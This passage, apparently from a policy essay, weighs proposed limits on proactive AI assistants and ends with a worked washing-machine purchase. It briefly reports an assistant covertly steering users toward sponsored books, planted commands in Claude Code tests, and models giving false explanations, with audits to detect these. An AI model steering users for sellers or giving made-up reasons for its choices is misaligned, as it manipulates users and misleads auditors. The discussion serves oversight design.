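A cap on interruptions addresses both lost concentration and declining attention. Programmers preferred an assistant that made fewer suggestions, and Claude Code's testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session. These results support fewer interruptions, but they don't establish how many a day to allow.

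A daily limit on messages will delay or block some useful offers. If the limit is five and a price drop on a television the user bought would be the sixth message, the deadline for claiming a refund may pass before the user hears about it. It would help to hold less urgent offers for a daily summary and to exempt warnings about serious and immediate dangers. The exemption needs its own definition, or companies will classify ordinary sales as urgent to avoid the limit.

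Compliance is easy to measure from the assistant's log if the count includes decisions and not just notifications. Otherwise a company could stay within a limit of five by putting twenty questions into one message.

### Inferences that users can see, correct and outlive

A user can't correct a guess they don't know about. If an assistant recommends only quiet restaurants because its user once complained about noise, it could add a line such as "Quiet places only, because of your comment in May", with a way to change that preference. This helps people see which options the assistant has left out and why.

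A correction can teach an assistant when a preference applies, as one did in the smart home. But explanations can hinder users, as they did the army pilots. It seems sensible for an assistant to give a short reason and offer more detail on request, though researchers have not compared this with giving no reason.

Showing an inference can also embarrass the user. A message that begins "Because you searched for divorce lawyers" should not appear on a shared family screen. And a language model can write a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached the suggestion. An auditor can test the reason by changing the stored inference and repeating the request. If the assistant still recommends only quiet restaurants after the user deletes the preference for quiet, either the reason was false or the deletion didn't work.

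Making inferred preferences expire would protect people from guesses that were once right but no longer are. Someone who spent the spring looking for a flat doesn't need flat listings in December. Yang's tests support the general worry about outdated information, since earlier conversation often led models to resist a new instruction. But this happened within a single conversation, so expiry after six months would not have helped. A rule that a present instruction outranks an inferred preference would have been more useful. The case for expiry itself is an argument without experimental evidence.

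The drawback is that users may have to repeat themselves. Forgetting a nut allergy would be dangerous, so facts the user has stated should last until the user changes them. Guesses could last for different periods, perhaps a month for a holiday and two years for a shoe size. When a guess expires, the assistant can ask about it if it matters. It should not renew the guess merely because the user accepted suggestions based on it, or it will repeat the learning loop of the Friday lunches.

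A tester can plant a preference in an account, move the clock forward and see whether the suggestions change. Checking the list of memories is not enough, because the assistant may have copied the preference into a summary stored elsewhere.

### No payments from sellers in suggestions

The strongest evidence supports keeping sellers' payments from influencing which suggestions an assistant makes and how it words them. In the e-book experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the assistant was instructed to persuade them, and most people noticed no bias. The experiment tested instructions, not payments, but a company that earns commissions has a reason to give such instructions, or to train a model to increase sales until it persuades without them.

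Disclosure is a weaker remedy, since a warning and labels made no clear difference. Article 26 adds a confirmation step, which stops an assistant from buying a sponsored product without the user's approval. But by the time the assistant asks for confirmation, it has already chosen what to recommend and what to say about the alternatives.

A ban would cost users money if it ended free assistants. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Muse has a free tier, subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and no advertising inside the product. Meta also promises to keep conversations away from its advertising systems, but it could revoke that policy. If Meta takes a cut of transactions, as Zuckerberg has said it plans to, that income may help fund the free tier.

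One compromise is to charge every seller the same fixed fee for a completed purchase and keep the fee out of the model's training and instructions. This would remove the assistant's incentive to favor one shop over another, but the assistant would still have an incentive to favor a purchase over a repair or a refund.

An auditor with access to the system can test for influence by swapping which seller pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant handles 1,000 requests in which shops A and B sell equally good products. It recommends A 48% of the time when B pays and 60% of the time when A pays. That 12-point difference is far more than chance would explain. The auditor should also compare how the assistant describes each product and what it asks the shopper, since both can favour a sponsor before any recommendation appears.

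### Lockouts in sensitive matters

On some subjects, even a polite suggestion can do harm, because the user may not have decided what they want or may be distressed to learn what the assistant has guessed. For example, few people want an assistant to bring up the end of their marriage. A lockout would stop the assistant from raising these subjects first, but users could still ask about them.

Conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle had potential for disempowerment far more often than those about software. But users had mostly asked for that advice, so this indicates where influence is risky but doesn't show whether unrequested help increases the risk. Slanted autocomplete did shift people's opinions on political questions, even though they hadn't asked for advice. Nobody has tested a lockout, and the driving standards that inspired it addressed a different harm.

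A broad lockout would also block useful help. An assistant barred from raising health could not warn a user that two medicines interact, and one barred from raising money could not remind a user about an unclaimed benefit. A narrower version would forbid unrequested acts in all sensitive matters, but would forbid unrequested suggestions only about choices that depend heavily on personal values, such as how to vote, what to believe or whether to leave a partner. Users could still raise these subjects themselves, and the assistant could still warn them of serious danger.

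The subjects are difficult to define, but one starting point is the special categories in data protection law, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising targeted with such data. The special categories leave out debt and bereavement, and software will sometimes fail to recognise a subject they cover. Testers could check for such failures by filling an account with indirect signs, such as messages about a miscarriage, and seeing whether the assistant starts recommending prams or counselling.

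### Compulsory holdout tests

A holdout test can find shifts that users don't notice, as the randomised comparison in the e-book experiment did. Requiring large providers to run such tests would therefore give regulators information they can't get from complaints, ratings or acceptance rates.

The method is strongly supported, but measuring a shift protects nobody unless someone acts on the result. A company could also choose an outcome it expects to do well on, such as whether users open the morning brief. It should have to register its outcomes beforehand, include purchases and messages to other people among them, and let an independent reviewer ask a sample of users whether they endorse the change. The auditor can check the records of who was assigned to which group.

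Some users will miss help during the test, which is tolerable if each person goes without suggestions only briefly and still receives urgent warnings. The rule could exempt companies with too few users to measure anything.

### Grading the limits

In the table, "strong" means that randomised experiments with people support the limit fairly directly. "Partial" means that experiments or usage records support part of the case for the limit. "Argued only" means that the case rests on reasoning or on studies of something else.

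| Limit | Harm it addresses | Grade | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, but do not act, when an act is hard to undo | Consequences the user did not approve | Partial | No comparison with real unrequested acts by an AI assistant |
| Let users set initiative for each kind of task | Permission that spreads to other tasks | Partial | No test of settings chosen by users against identical imposed ones |
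| Cap interruptions | Lost concentration and approval fatigue | Partial | No evidence for a particular number |
| Show inferences and let users correct them | Hidden mistakes and hidden options | Partial | Explanations sometimes make performance worse |
| Make inferred preferences expire | Being held to an old wish | Argued only | No test of expiry |
| Keep sellers' payments out of suggestions | Steering towards sponsors | Strong | The experiment varied instructions, not payments |
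| Lock out initiative in sensitive matters | Influence on choices that depend on personal values | Argued only | No test of a lockout |
| Require holdout tests | Shifts that nobody notices | Strong | No evidence that compulsory tests lead companies to change their designs |

A low evidence grade is not a reason to reject a limit that places little burden on users. Expiry takes users hardly any effort if it applies only to the assistant's guesses about them. A broad lockout could deprive users of a great deal, so it needs better evidence before anyone adopts it.

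### Three limits that do less than they promise

Requiring approval works better when it is limited to acts that are high-stakes or hard to undo. When every act needs approval, people stop reading the requests, as the planted commands in Claude Code suggest. An assistant that asks before it files a receipt uses up attention that its user will need when it asks about a lease.

A general notice that the assistant may be biased appeals to companies because it is cheap. However, warnings did not reduce the effect of slanted autocomplete. A political warning did make people resist a chatbot, but it also weakened the effect of the chatbot's good advice. A message such as "This shop pays us €12 if you buy" at least gives the user a specific fact to consider, though the evidence on labels suggests that it won't be enough.

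A ban on unrequested help would prevent unrequested steering, but users would lose a great deal, including information about drug interactions and refunds they didn't know to ask about, and suggestions that probably helped students write working code. Sellers could still influence users, because an assistant can recommend a sponsored product in answer to a direct question.

### Would limits hurt the people who need help most?

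People who are ill, exhausted, or bad at paperwork have the most to gain from an assistant that acts without being asked. They are also the least likely to adjust its settings or respond to its offers of help. Someone with severe depression may ignore five reminders to renew a prescription, and would be better off if the assistant renewed it. A limit designed for a busy executive could leave such a patient without medicine.

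Most of the limits would allow the assistant to speak up, and several would make its offers easier to trust. For actions, it is best to agree in advance. The patient can authorise renewals on a good day, perhaps with a doctor or relative present, and set a date to review the arrangement. But some people will never do this, and for them asking first has a real drawback. Holdout tests should report results separately for groups such as older people and people with disabilities, so that an average benefit doesn't hide harm to those who depend on the assistant most.

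People who need more help are often the easiest to exploit. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, since exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. An assistant that can detect when a user is too tired to deal with a form can also detect when that user is too tired to compare prices. The case for keeping sellers' payments out of assistants is therefore stronger for people who need more help, although the case for asking them before every act is weaker.

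### What if users prefer to delegate?

The second objection is that adults may not want to decide. Most people don't enjoy choosing an electricity supplier, and delegating the choice to an assistant is itself an exercise of agency. Requiring them to confirm the choice treats them as children. The proposed Digital Fairness Act accommodates this objection by letting consumers waive confirmation unless the provider has a conflict of interest.

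The objection succeeds against limits that users can't waive even when an act affects only them and is easy to undo, but it is weaker against other limits. People need to know roughly what they are delegating. Someone who thinks the assistant is looking for the cheapest electricity has not agreed to let it look for the deal with the highest commission. Permissions should also expire, because one given for a single afternoon can otherwise remain in force for months. An expiry date still lets people delegate as much as they like, and it occasionally reminds them that they have delegated something.

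An assistant can create a user's wish to delegate, as happened with the Friday lunches, and defenders of limits sometimes cite this as a reason to discount that wish. But a regulator could use the same argument to dismiss any preference it dislikes. The argument should count only where a holdout test shows that the assistant's offers increased delegation, and where users reject the change when they learn about it. Limits are firmer when other people's interests are involved, because a user can waive the right to approve their own grocery order but not a friend's interest in getting an honest answer to an invitation.

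### Buying a washing machine

Suppose a woman in Dublin writes to her assistant, "My washing machine has died. Find me a new one under €600, delivered by Saturday." She has set purchases to "offer only".

The assistant searches her mail and finds that she bought the old machine 20 months ago. It tells her that EU law gives buyers a guarantee of at least two years, so the shop may have to repair it free of charge. She didn't ask about this, and a ban on unrequested help would have stopped the assistant from telling her. An assistant that earned a commission on new machines would have had a reason not to mention it. She answers that she broke the machine herself when she moved house, so the guarantee won't help.

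Three years ago she complained about a neighbour, and the assistant guessed from this that she wants quiet appliances. That guess has expired, so the assistant asks whether noise matters. She says it doesn't, because the machine will be in the garage. Her mail also contains a hospital letter about a pregnancy. The assistant could infer that she will soon need a larger drum, but the lockout prevents it from raising the subject. If she mentions the baby herself, it can take the extra washing into account.

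It then shows her a table of three machines with the same facts about each, including price, running costs, repair record and delivery date. Below the table, it notes that it left out 14 models wider than the 60-centimetre space she measured last year, and she can change that figure. It also mentions a €630 machine she might want to know about. That machine is €30 over her budget but would cost €25 a year less to run, so it would make up the difference in a little more than a year. No seller has paid to appear in the table, and an auditor can test this by changing which shops pay the company and repeating the request.

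She picks a machine at €540. Returning a washing machine is a nuisance even where the law allows it, so the assistant asks her before ordering and shows her the shop, the total with delivery, and the return terms. The shop's website offers an extended warranty sold as insurance, which the assistant leaves out of the basket. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it might not protect her on the warranty.

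The request for approval arrives while she is on a plane, and the deadline for Saturday delivery passes. Because the assistant asked first, she gets the machine on Monday instead and spends €15 at a launderette. She could have avoided this by telling the assistant that morning to order any of the three machines for up to €600 if she had not replied by six o'clock.

After the delivery, the assistant could suggest several things, including a dryer, a detergent subscription and a service plan. The shopper's limit of three unrequested messages a day would allow all of them, but she has set shopping suggestions to a weekly summary, so the assistant holds them until Sunday. The company also runs a holdout test that hides machines slightly over budget from one shopper in ten. A month later, an independent reviewer tells both groups how suggesting these machines affects what people buy, and asks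 whether they would have wanted to see them.
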